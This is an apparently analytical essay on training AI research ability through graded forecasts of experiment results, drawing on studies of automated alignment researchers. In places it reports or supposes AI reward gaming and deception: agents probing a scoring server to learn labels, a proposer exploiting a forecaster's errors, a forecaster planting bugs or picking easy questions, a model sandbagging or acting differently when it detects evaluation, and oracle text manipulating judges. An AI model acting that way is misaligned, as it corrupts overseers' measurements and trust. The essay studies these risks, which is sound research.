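Choosing some experiments at random worsens results only modestly. Suppose a laboratory runs the top-ranked change 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the sixteen at random. With Opus 5.5's correlation, the average advantage over a random choice falls from 1.24σ to 1.11σ.

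The added noise is a much larger drawback. Each change below the top has a probability of 0.1/16 = 0.00625, so the program has to multiply its score by 160, compared with only 1.1 for the top-ranked change. Suppose every forecast has a squared error of exactly 1. The total over sixteen forecasts is 16, but the weighted score is 1.1 in about ten episodes out of eleven and 160 in the others, with a standard deviation of about 46. Estimating the total with a standard error of 10% would take more than 800 episodes. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) makes the same point about paying human experts, since small probabilities produce highly variable payments and large worst-case losses for the payer.

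Capping the weights at, say, 10 would avoid the rare huge rewards that make training unstable, but it would also bring back the steering incentive. A change with a probability of 0.00625 and a weight of 10 contributes only a sixteenth of its proper score, so the forecaster would again gain by keeping hard-to-predict experiments away from the top.

To avoid random choices altogether, the proxy paper proposes asking for forecasts of something that can be observed for every option, whichever one the organisation picks. For training recipes, this could be the loss after a short run. If a short run takes a hundredth of the computing time of a full run, grading all sixteen forecasts takes 16% of the computing time of one full run, and the laboratory can always pick the change it likes best. However, the forecasts are only as useful as the short runs are for predicting the full ones.

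*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has forecasters compete, with each one's gain equal to the others' loss. If two forecasters both steer the laboratory from A to B, both their errors fall from 0.24 to 0.09, and neither gains on the other. The paper proves that two competing forecasters have good incentives even if the laboratory always picks the option with the best average forecast. If the laboratory picks an option they disagree on whenever one exists, the incentives for honesty become strict, and in equilibrium it still chooses the best option. However, two copies of the same language model are likely to share mistaken beliefs. If both wrongly dismissed a change, no disagreement would prompt the laboratory to test it.

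### Erasure as the source of chance

A laboratory that uses random erasure already has the randomness it needs. When an erasure hides the forecasts, nobody can use them to choose, so the laboratory can draw an experiment from the pool by lot. If an erasure has probability ε and each of the sixteen changes is equally likely to be drawn, the expected reward is

(ε/16) × Σ E[s(F_k, o_k)].

This is the same sum as before, multiplied by a constant. Every graded forecast has the same weight, so the program doesn't need to divide by anything. In all other episodes, the laboratory can run the most promising change without randomizing, and the forecaster gets no reward for it.

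With ε at 10%, the laboratory runs the same mix of experiments as under the weighted scheme, about 900 favourites and 100 random draws for every 1,000 pools. It gives up the favourites' scores as training rewards, but this loses little because the favourite supplies only one of the sixteen equally weighted terms in the sum. The training signal is still scarce, since only 100 forecasts earn a reward. The laboratory could get more by running several changes from each erased pool.

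The draw has to cover the whole pool of changes. If a program uses the forecasts to cut sixteen changes to a shortlist of five and then draws from the shortlist, the forecaster can avoid being graded on a hard-to-predict change by keeping it off the shortlist. The same can happen if the forecaster helps decide which changes enter the pool.

The laboratory can still use the favourites' results by putting them in the forecaster's prompt, as Wang and colleagues did with past results, as long as it doesn't use them to reward the forecaster. They will be a biased sample of what the laboratory could have tried, which is another reason to include the random draws.

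### Forecasts as a reward

In all these cases, the forecaster chooses from a list that something else wrote. Lin and colleagues instead used forecasts to train the system that writes the list. Their proposer, a version of Qwen3.8-27B, suggests changes to a training recipe, and GPT-6 Sol predicts how much each change will help. The proposer's reward is the predicted gain, adjusted for validity and variety.

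A typical training schedule requires 25,600 proposals (100 updates, with 32 situations per update and 8 proposals per situation), far too many to test with real runs. Lin and colleagues used only 200 real runs, starting with 100 results in GPT-6 Sol's prompt and adding 100 more during training.

The proposer may learn to find changes that the forecaster overrates. One such change, which the initial records didn't cover, altered how many tokens Nanochat processed before each update of its weights. GPT-6 Sol gave it a reward of between 0.7 and 1.25, while the real results were worth about −1.46 on the same scale. When the records stayed fixed, this reward pushed the share of Nanochat proposals using the change from about 30% to 79% by step 64, and the recipes got worse.

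To fix this, Lin and colleagues paused training three times and ran the proposals that the forecaster rated highest. The first batch included seven proposals with the Nanochat change, and five of them made the recipe worse. After reading these results, GPT-6 Sol gave the change a reward of −1.66, and the change's share of Nanochat proposals fell to 8% by step 64. The forecaster had been wrong about a change it had no information about. Its weights never changed and it received no reward, so it had no incentive to steer anyone.

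Lin and colleagues tested the trained proposer on held-out tasks by actually running its proposals, and it did well. On language models that generate text one token at a time, its proposals lowered the loss by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte. GPT-6 Sol's proposals lowered it by 0.0065, or by 0.0062 when the model could read 300 past results. Without the training, Qwen3.8-27B's proposals raised the loss by 0.0079 on average. Training also cut the share of harmful proposals from 70% to 39%.

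Most of the advantage came from one family of recipes, Qwen3, where the average gain was 0.068. Across the other three families, the average gain was 0.0044, compared with at most 0.0031 for any other method. On Nanochat, the average proposal was still slightly harmful. But the skill seems to carry over to unfamiliar recipes. When Lin and colleagues removed everything about Qwen3 from the training and the records, the proposer's average gain on Qwen3 was still 0.054, compared with 0.022 for the best alternative.

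The whole procedure cost $56,100, including $16,100 to train the proposer. That is slightly less than the $60,000 needed to collect 300 past results and put them in a prompt, but far less than the $16 million or more it would have cost to run every proposed experiment to determine its reward.

### Which proposals to run

Running the highest-rated proposals seems to conflict with the advice to grade experiments drawn at random. With the same number of real runs, Lin and colleagues got an average gain of 0.0171 by choosing the top-rated proposals and 0.0108 by choosing at random.

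Choosing experiments at random can leave an overrated change untested for a long time. Random selection picked none of the Nanochat proposals with the harmful change in the first batch, so the forecaster kept rewarding that change until the second batch corrected its forecasts. The proposer responded more slowly, and the change's share of Nanochat proposals still rose to 80% shortly after the second batch before it fell.

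However, the difference in final gains had another cause. The first random batch happened to include a change to how OLMo recipes mix information between tokens, which improved the loss by 1.43% on the task where it ran. GPT-6 Sol then favoured the change on other OLMo tasks. By the end, it appeared in 53% of the proposals for held-out OLMo tasks, where it made the loss worse by an average of 0.0164. The average gain on OLMo was −0.0064 with random choice and 0.0074 with top-rated choice. OLMo accounts for 29 of the 60 test situations, which is enough to explain the whole difference between the two methods, and they did about equally well on the other families.

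One unlucky record is weak evidence for always running the experiments that forecasts favour. Repeating the run with another seed probably wouldn't have helped, because a gain of 1.43% is well above the seed noise that Lin and colleagues measured on other OLMo tasks. The change probably helped on that task and hurt on others, so running it on a second task would have been a better check.

### Correcting the forecasts or retraining the forecaster

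Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) also replaced real runs with forecasts, but corrected the forecasts with a formula. They trained AI agents to write programs for data-science competitions, and a copy of the same base language model predicted each program's score. They describe a predicted score as

predicted score = real score + bias + noise.

A smaller training step reduces the effect of the noise, which is different each time. The bias always pushes in the same direction, and the proven limit on training's final error includes a term proportional to the square of the largest bias. More training doesn't shrink this term.

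To correct the bias, they actually ran about 10% of the groups of programs and compared the real scores with the predicted ones. A program then fitted a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones and updated it as new results came in. It also gave the real results more weight whenever the predictions became less accurate. The table shows the computing time and the agents' average percentile on competition leaderboards not used in training.

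| Source of reward | 4-billion-parameter agent | 9-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | 15.2 (883 GPU-hours) | 18.8 (1,174 GPU-hours) |
| Forecasts only | 12.9 (269 GPU-hours) | 16.1 (330 GPU-hours) |
| Corrected forecasts and some real runs | 16.4 (286 GPU-hours) | 21.6 (349 GPU-hours) |

Corrected forecasts cut computing time by more than two thirds and produced slightly better agents than real runs did. In theory, training with corrected forecasts should approach the same best result as training on real runs, which doesn't explain why the agents were better. Mixing uncorrected forecasts with the same share of real runs produced worse agents than using real runs alone.

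The fitted curve can only rise or stay flat, so it can shrink the gap between two programs but can't reverse their order. This matters for cases like the Nanochat change, because the curve can't correct a forecaster that ranks a bad program above a good one. Adding real results to the forecaster's prompt can reverse the order, as it did for Lin and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' method is simpler, though, and works well if the forecaster ranks programs correctly but misjudges how good they are.

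Lee and colleagues trained a forecaster, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. The model has 9 billion parameters. It reads two programs and gives the probability that each will score higher. It picked the higher-scoring program in 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs, compared with 54.5% before training. On the 501 pairs where neither program had appeared in training, its accuracy was 71.5%. Every task in the test also appeared in training, so these figures don't show how well it would do on a new kind of task.

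They argue that a forecaster shouldn't imagine a whole run, with its training logs and intermediate results. Such a simulation uses only the program and the task description, so it adds no information about the result. They prove that it can never lead to better choices than the best direct judgement from the same inputs. A real forecaster may fall well short of that judgement, so working through the steps could still help, as extra reasoning helped the strongest models predict Kaggle results. Experiment forecasts are already partly in line with this advice, because they are scored only on the final number.

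A forecast of which program will win can still lead to a bad choice. In an example from the same paper, one program always scores 0.6, while another has a 51% chance of scoring 0.61 and otherwise scores 0. The second program wins more often, but its expected score is about 0.31. Someone choosing between experiments that might crash should therefore ask for their expected scores instead of the likely winner.

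Lee and colleagues put ForeCritic inside AI agents that search for better programs. In two of these agents, it replaced every run before the final submission. The time per task fell from 3,164 seconds to 725 in one agent and from 3,711 to 497 in the other, while average scores fell by less than 0.01. With a forecaster that was right on only 56% of pairs, the scores fell by 0.10 and 0.13. These averages cover ten tasks with one run each, so small differences mean little, but a weak forecaster seems to do real harm when the agent has no results to correct the forecasts.

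ForeCritic's probabilities were also well calibrated. When it gave one program at least a 90% chance of winning, which it did for 38% of pairs, it was right 95% of the time. A laboratory could accept those forecasts and run both programs only when the probability is below 90%. The laboratory would still need to run a random sample of the high-probability pairs, because otherwise it wouldn't notice if ForeCritic started making confident errors on a new kind of program.

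The same applies to a forecaster used as a reward. The top-rated proposals show where training is about to exploit an error, but they are a poor guide to the forecaster's overall accuracy because they include the proposals it overrates most. Lin and colleagues' 100 additional runs cost about $155 each. Using ten of those runs to test proposals drawn at random from the full set would have given a rough but fair check for about $1,550. To avoid repeating the OLMo mistake, a developer could keep a surprising result out of the forecaster's prompt until the same change has worked on a second task.

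## Parts of research that an experiment forecast does not score

If forecasts let a few runs replace many, they may capture most of what makes research valuable. The argument is that good research is mostly a matter of choosing good experiments, that choosing well depends on knowing what results to expect, and that a program can grade predictions of results. If all of that is true, a developer could train most of a researcher's skill without asking anyone whether a piece of research is good.

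### The argument from choice of experiments

*TasteVal* provides good evidence that the choice of experiments matters. It gives a model a fixed research problem and a budget of 40 GPU-hours. The model designs the experiments and a separate coding agent runs them, so the model's programming skill doesn't affect the result. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time counts as having twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on this scale against the best human attempts at eight tasks, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

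A program can grade a prediction when it can also run the experiment and measure the result, but it is less clear whether good choices of experiment depend on expected results. A laboratory also has to know what each result would be worth, which depends on its goals, and a good forecaster doesn't automatically choose well. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to estimate the chance that a biological hypothesis is true, given the results of related experiments. Training with a proper scoring rule made its probabilities much more accurate. But when they simply asked the trained model which experiment to look at next, it chose no better than untrained models.

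The choice of experiments improved when a program used trained models' forecasts to calculate how much information each experiment was likely to yield. The first experiment chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the first one chosen by the best model that was only prompted. That figure may overstate the method's advantage, because a trained model also supplied the probabilities used to measure the information. The method had only a slight lead over Claude Opus 5 on another measure, how quickly the correct answer became more probable.

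The weakest of the three claims is that good research is mostly a matter of choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but it fixes the problem in advance. *TastyBench*, a blog post about a similar benchmark, separates strategic taste, "picking what mountain to climb on", from tactical taste, which is choosing how to climb it. Experiment forecasts help mainly with tactical taste.

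### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of how far a single score can take a research project. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The score is the "performance gap recovered",

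PGR = (s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after learning from it, and c is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model could reach 80%, and it actually reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task where models predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then proposed methods, trained models and shared their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so part of the gain may have come from fitting the test.

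The best method also worked on other data, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best worked on mathematics but worsened results on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the score on a helpfulness test rose by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They identify the method as one that had a PGR of 0.78, although *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls it the agents' most effective. The test therefore doesn't show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would do at production scale.

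An experiment forecaster could have predicted both the 0.78 and the 0.5 points, and a program would have graded both forecasts as accurate. The first would have taken much less work to check, but Anthropic would have learned whether the method was useful only from the second.

### What people still had to do

The weak-to-strong project had about as clear a score as research ever has, and a lot of the work still lay outside it.

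An experiment forecast does not score the choice of question, because someone has to decide what to study before anyone can forecast a result. People at Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has a single objective measure, and Anthropic notes that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. Baig and colleagues describe a more typical situation in one of the prompts for TASTE, their benchmark of safety proposals. Tests of a defence keep giving high scores, but new attacks get through once the product is released, and they ask what research would help. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave eight language models 80 pairs of possible next steps for published machine-learning projects. The models agreed with the papers' authors between 45% and 67.5% of the time, though the authors may not have chosen the best direction.

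A person or an AI system also has to invent the candidates. One of the agents' stranger methods, Overlap Density, checks how well each of the weak model's labels fits the strong model's internal representation of similar examples. It trains on the half that fit best, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. A good forecaster might have predicted that score from the code, but only after an agent had thought of the method and written the code. Forecasts can help train a system that proposes candidates, as Lin and colleagues found, but the forecasts only sort its proposals.

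Current models are weak at proposing research when they have no score to guide them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six language models with papers that human researchers later published. The models chose similar tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which rated the AI proposals furthest below the papers on expected success.

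People needed several attempts to design the measurement. The scoring server returned a PGR for each set of predictions, so an agent could change its answer to one question, resubmit, and learn the correct label from whether the score rose. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. A forecaster that understood them could have earned full marks by predicting the inflated scores.

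Someone also has to interpret the result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues trace the disappointing test on Claude Sonnet 4 to a weak signal from the underlying model, which had to state its preference between two replies as a single letter. They suspect this format was at fault, not the method. The next step is to ask the model differently if they are right, and to drop the method if they are wrong. A forecast of the 0.5 points doesn't help decide between these explanations. A second experiment could, and a program could grade forecasts of its result too, but somebody has to think of the explanations first.

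Sometimes a score leaves out a useful anomaly. Suppose a method gets a negative PGR because the model's weight updates grew out of control. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out that a search program that looks only at the final score may abandon the idea, while an agent that reads the training logs can fix a setting and rerun the method. An experiment forecast has the same limitation as the search program. If the forecaster predicted 0.6 and the result was −0.2, training will make it more pessimistic about similar methods, even if the idea was good.

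Finally, research sometimes needs a new concept before there is anything to measure. People had worried for years about supervising AI systems smarter than themselves, but no such systems existed to experiment on. A 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues made the problem testable by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. Forecasting an existing quantity would not have produced that idea, and every PGR in Anthropic's study depends on it.

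### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

Anthropic's second study suggests that AI systems can take over from people in inventing methods when people supply the measurements. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. An evaluation program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, and combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

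For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing methods, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could revise their methods after seeing scores, which the researchers couldn't, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, a selection that favours lucky ones. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities.

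Chen, Wen and Kirchner also compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. So people may not be needed to invent candidates for problems like these, even though a forecast doesn't score that part of research. The agents didn't need a forecaster either, because 30-minute runs are short enough to try everything that looks promising. Anthropic's summary of the April study similarly suggests that the volume of ideas may make up for a lack of taste. Forecasts are more useful when each run takes days.

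The methods generalized beyond their benchmarks. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on a simulated behaviour audit to 65%. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

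Even here a program could record a success and miss part of the damage. A method fails the check on general abilities only if its scores drop by more than noise could explain, in practice about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, yet all ten methods passed. A forecaster that always predicted "pass" would have been right every time. Testing on more questions would catch smaller drops, but people have to decide which abilities to test and how large a loss they can accept. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. When a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve.

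### Easy questions and unsurprising results

If a developer lets the forecaster choose its own questions and rewards it for accurate answers, the forecaster is rewarded for choosing easy ones. An honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25 when the odds are even, about 0.01 when one outcome is 99% likely, and zero when the outcome is certain. It could get a perfect score by asking whether training with a learning rate of zero will lower the loss. A learning rate of zero leaves the weights unchanged, so the answer is already known to be no and nobody would learn anything from the experiment.

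The developer could instead reward the forecaster for how much it beats a simpler forecaster on the same question. Trivial questions would then earn nothing, because both would get them right. But the forecaster would gain by writing questions that the simpler one gets wrong for unimportant reasons. If it also writes the code, it could plant an obscure bug that the simpler forecaster misses, predict the crash, and earn a large reward. The developer can avoid this by having someone else write the questions, but then the forecaster isn't graded on writing questions, which is part of research.

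There is a related problem even when someone else asks the questions: the more surely people can predict a result, the less they learn by running the experiment. Information theory makes this exact. If an experiment has two possible results and one of them has probability p, the average information from seeing the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The expected information from a yes-or-no experiment is 1 bit when the probability p of a yes is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. A forecaster therefore gets its best scores on the experiments that are, by this measure, least worth running.

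An unpredictable result isn't always informative, however. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, and it teaches nothing about biology. What matters is how much the result will change the researcher's mind about some hypothesis θ. Igoe and colleagues calculate this as

EIG = H(θ) − E[H(θ | result)],

the uncertainty about the hypothesis now, minus the average uncertainty that will remain afterward. Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and an experiment gives the right verdict on it 90% of the time. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the experiment and 0.47 bits after it, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. An experiment that comes out positive half the time whether or not the hypothesis is true gains nothing.

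Forecasts can help find informative experiments as well as promising ones, but someone has to state the hypothesis first. A laboratory that used forecasts to choose informative experiments would stop running those its forecaster could already predict reliably. The remaining experiments would be harder to predict, so the forecaster's recorded accuracy could fall even while the forecaster improved.

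The laboratory should still test a random sample of the confident forecasts. When a forecast gives an outcome a 99% probability, the result provides about 0.015 bits of information if that outcome occurs, but 6.6 bits if it doesn't.

### Empirical and conceptual alignment research

How much these gaps matter depends on the kind of research, and alignment research includes some of the hardest kinds to grade. Carlsmith is most hopeful about research with a clear number to improve, less hopeful about ordinary empirical science, and least hopeful about conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking. In empirical science, people ask whether an experimental result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what new predictions it makes. His examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. He groups mathematics with the empirical sciences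 because mathematicians have reliable ways to check a proof.

Both of Anthropic's studies had a clear number to improve. Much other alignment research resembles biology or physics, and Carlsmith calls it empirical alignment research. A researcher might train a model to cheat on programming tasks and test whether it then becomes dishonest elsewhere. An experiment forecast could cover the measured rate of dishonesty, but not whether the finding is interesting or what explains it.

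Conceptual alignment research includes questions such as whether good behaviour in tests is evidence that a much more capable system would behave well with real power. People can't safely give such a system real power to find out. They could run a smaller experiment with a weaker model, and a program could grade forecasts of the result, but deciding whether that result bears on the original question is also conceptual work. Carlsmith thinks this work is harder to automate because people have a poor record of reaching agreement in such fields, which makes their judgement a weak training signal.

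Carlsmith still sees value in progress on measurable problems, because AI systems that are good at empirical research could do a huge amount of work on ways to evaluate the rest. They could test methods for helping people check AI output, study how models behave on tasks unlike their training, and look for signs that a model is deceiving its developers. Experiment forecasts could speed up much of that work. Carlsmith adds that the situation is different if a model is secretly working against its developers, because it might do poor work on purpose where people can't tell.

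### Forecasts of what people will think

One reply is that forecasts can cover human judgements as well as measurements like a loss or a yield. If people will eventually judge a piece of research, a system can predict their judgement now, and a program can compare the two later.

In *Contest*, Armstrong returns to the funder who backs both an oracle's choice and a random one. There are now a million AI safety projects to choose from, and after a year people judge which team did better. This does grade the choice of a research direction, but it needs human judges and each episode takes a year.

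Armstrong also describes a version for a counterfactual oracle. If an erasure hides the oracle's answer, the funder picks both teams at random and compares them after a year. The oracle's choice can't influence anyone in that case, but with a million teams to draw from, the team it named has about a one in a million chance of being picked as the first team. Nearly all of the year-long comparisons would not test the oracle's choice. A shorter list of teams would help, but someone would have to draw it up.

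In Wei Dai's entry, a counterfactual oracle predicts the best future posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. If an erasure hides the prediction, people write and vote on posts as usual, and a program compares the predicted posts with those that received the most votes. Without an erasure, researchers can read today something close to what they would have written months later. Wei Dai thought this could speed up safety research a lot while staying safe, because the oracle shows people only posts like their own.

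The oracle is rewarded for matching what forum members write and like, including their mistakes, which limits how good its posts can be. Scoring also requires a language model to judge whether two essays make the same argument, and Wei Dai noted that the oracle's text might attack that model. Another commenter asked what would happen if some of the future posts came from an AI system trying to manipulate readers. Wei Dai suggested using a private forum, which would reduce the risk but leave fewer authors to learn from.

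Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since built something similar with published papers in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*. They gave a model a research question and up to five earlier papers, and asked for a proposal. A program found the ten most similar papers from the following year, a language model rated how closely the proposal matched each one, and the highest rating became the score. They trained the models on proposals reconstructed from 2024 papers and tested them against 2025 papers. Training raised the average score of their largest model (14 billion parameters) from 63.0 to 69.7.

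The proposals also did fairly well on other measures. Graduate students compared 60 of them with proposals reconstructed from real papers, and the model's proposals won 25 times, lost 25 times and tied 10 times. A coding agent carried out two others with a little human help, and one of them, a new prompting method, raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17%.

Using old papers avoids the wait because the later papers already exist, but a proposal for next year still has to wait for next year's papers. The score also depends on human judgement, since authors chose what to work on and conference reviewers chose what to accept. Wang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours mainstream work and can be unfairly low for a good idea that nobody else pursued.

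This may not yet be a large problem for AI proposals. In *IdeaTaste*, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that most of those ideas were weak rather than overlooked. But reviewers can miss a good idea too. The problem would also grow as models improved, because a system with a better idea than its field's would score higher by proposing what the field was about to do anyway.

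### From graded forecasts to ungraded judgement

A developer may not need to grade every part of research. A model that became very good at predicting experiments might also become a good judge of research in general, much as a chemist with years in the laboratory often has a sense of which projects are worth starting.

Evidence from existing models is not encouraging. Claude Fable 5 got the best model score on TASTE, 60%, compared with about 77% for researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although neither had made a mistake on Zhao and colleagues' 36 pairs of training runs. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), and two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

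These scores come from only 92 pairs, so a model's true accuracy could be about 10 points higher or lower, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean that the model is worse than a coin flip. Baig and colleagues also found that some errors come from how the models read the question. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same prompt, the models paid too much attention to how well each one fitted it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report in their summary that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18.

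The human preferences may be unreliable as well. A commenter on the post by Baig and colleagues calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, and questioned whether the researchers or the models could form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could be right.

Models can learn human preferences from human ratings. In *TIGER* (2026), models trained on one of two PhD researchers' ratings of research ideas predicted that researcher's choices 77% and 80% of the time, and the other researcher's about 75% of the time. Models trained on ratings by AI systems did much worse, at 46% to 67%. Two researchers are a tiny sample, but the result suggests a way to teach this kind of judgement directly from people's ratings, without using experimental results.

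Even forecasting skill may not carry over well to new kinds of forecast. Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. Its confidence stayed sensible, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Depending on the area, it kept between 26% and 70% of the benefit of training on all three. Its confidence may have stayed sensible partly because half the hypotheses in every area were true, which wouldn't hold elsewhere. Mule and colleagues' small model similarly lost its lead over GPT-5 outside natural language processing. Research strategy differs from forecasting much more than these kinds of forecast differ from each other, so the skill may carry over to it even less well.

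Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, he argues that developers don't need to know the right answers. They can train a model on questions where people can recognise good reasoning but have no strong opinions about the answer, scoring how it responds to evidence and whether it notices important uncertainties. If the model learns to improve its beliefs and report them honestly, it may keep doing so on questions that nobody can grade. Experiment forecasts would suit this training well, because a program can score them by comparing two numbers, without relying on anyone's opinion.

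Clymer proposes testing this by withholding everything after, say, 2020 and seeing whether the model can forecast events better than people or rediscover important results. He says the approach works only if the model is already mostly honest and stays honest as its research becomes more complex. A model that mainly optimizes for high scores would do well on the graded questions, including forecasts, and then tell people whatever they wanted to hear.

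A commenter objected that a model can tell whether it is doing original research or work that people know how to evaluate, unless developers withhold so much knowledge that the model becomes much less useful. The difference is especially obvious with experiment forecasts, because a request for a validation loss to three decimal places looks nothing like a request for a plan to make AI safe. A model could easily learn to behave differently on the two.

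Another commenter replied that AI systems could speed up safety research without being trusted to run it. Systems that could do week-long machine-learning tasks, but had no interesting ideas, might speed up safety work five- to tenfold if they were cheap and fast enough. Others doubted that such tasks make up enough of the work.

A developer could test for transfer directly by training one copy of a model on experiment forecasts but not another, then asking both to judge the same research proposals. TASTE is too small to detect a modest effect. If exactly one copy was right on 40% of the pairs, the difference in accuracy on TASTE would have to reach about 13 percentage points to be twice its standard error. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 640 pairs with human judgements that other researchers mostly agree with.
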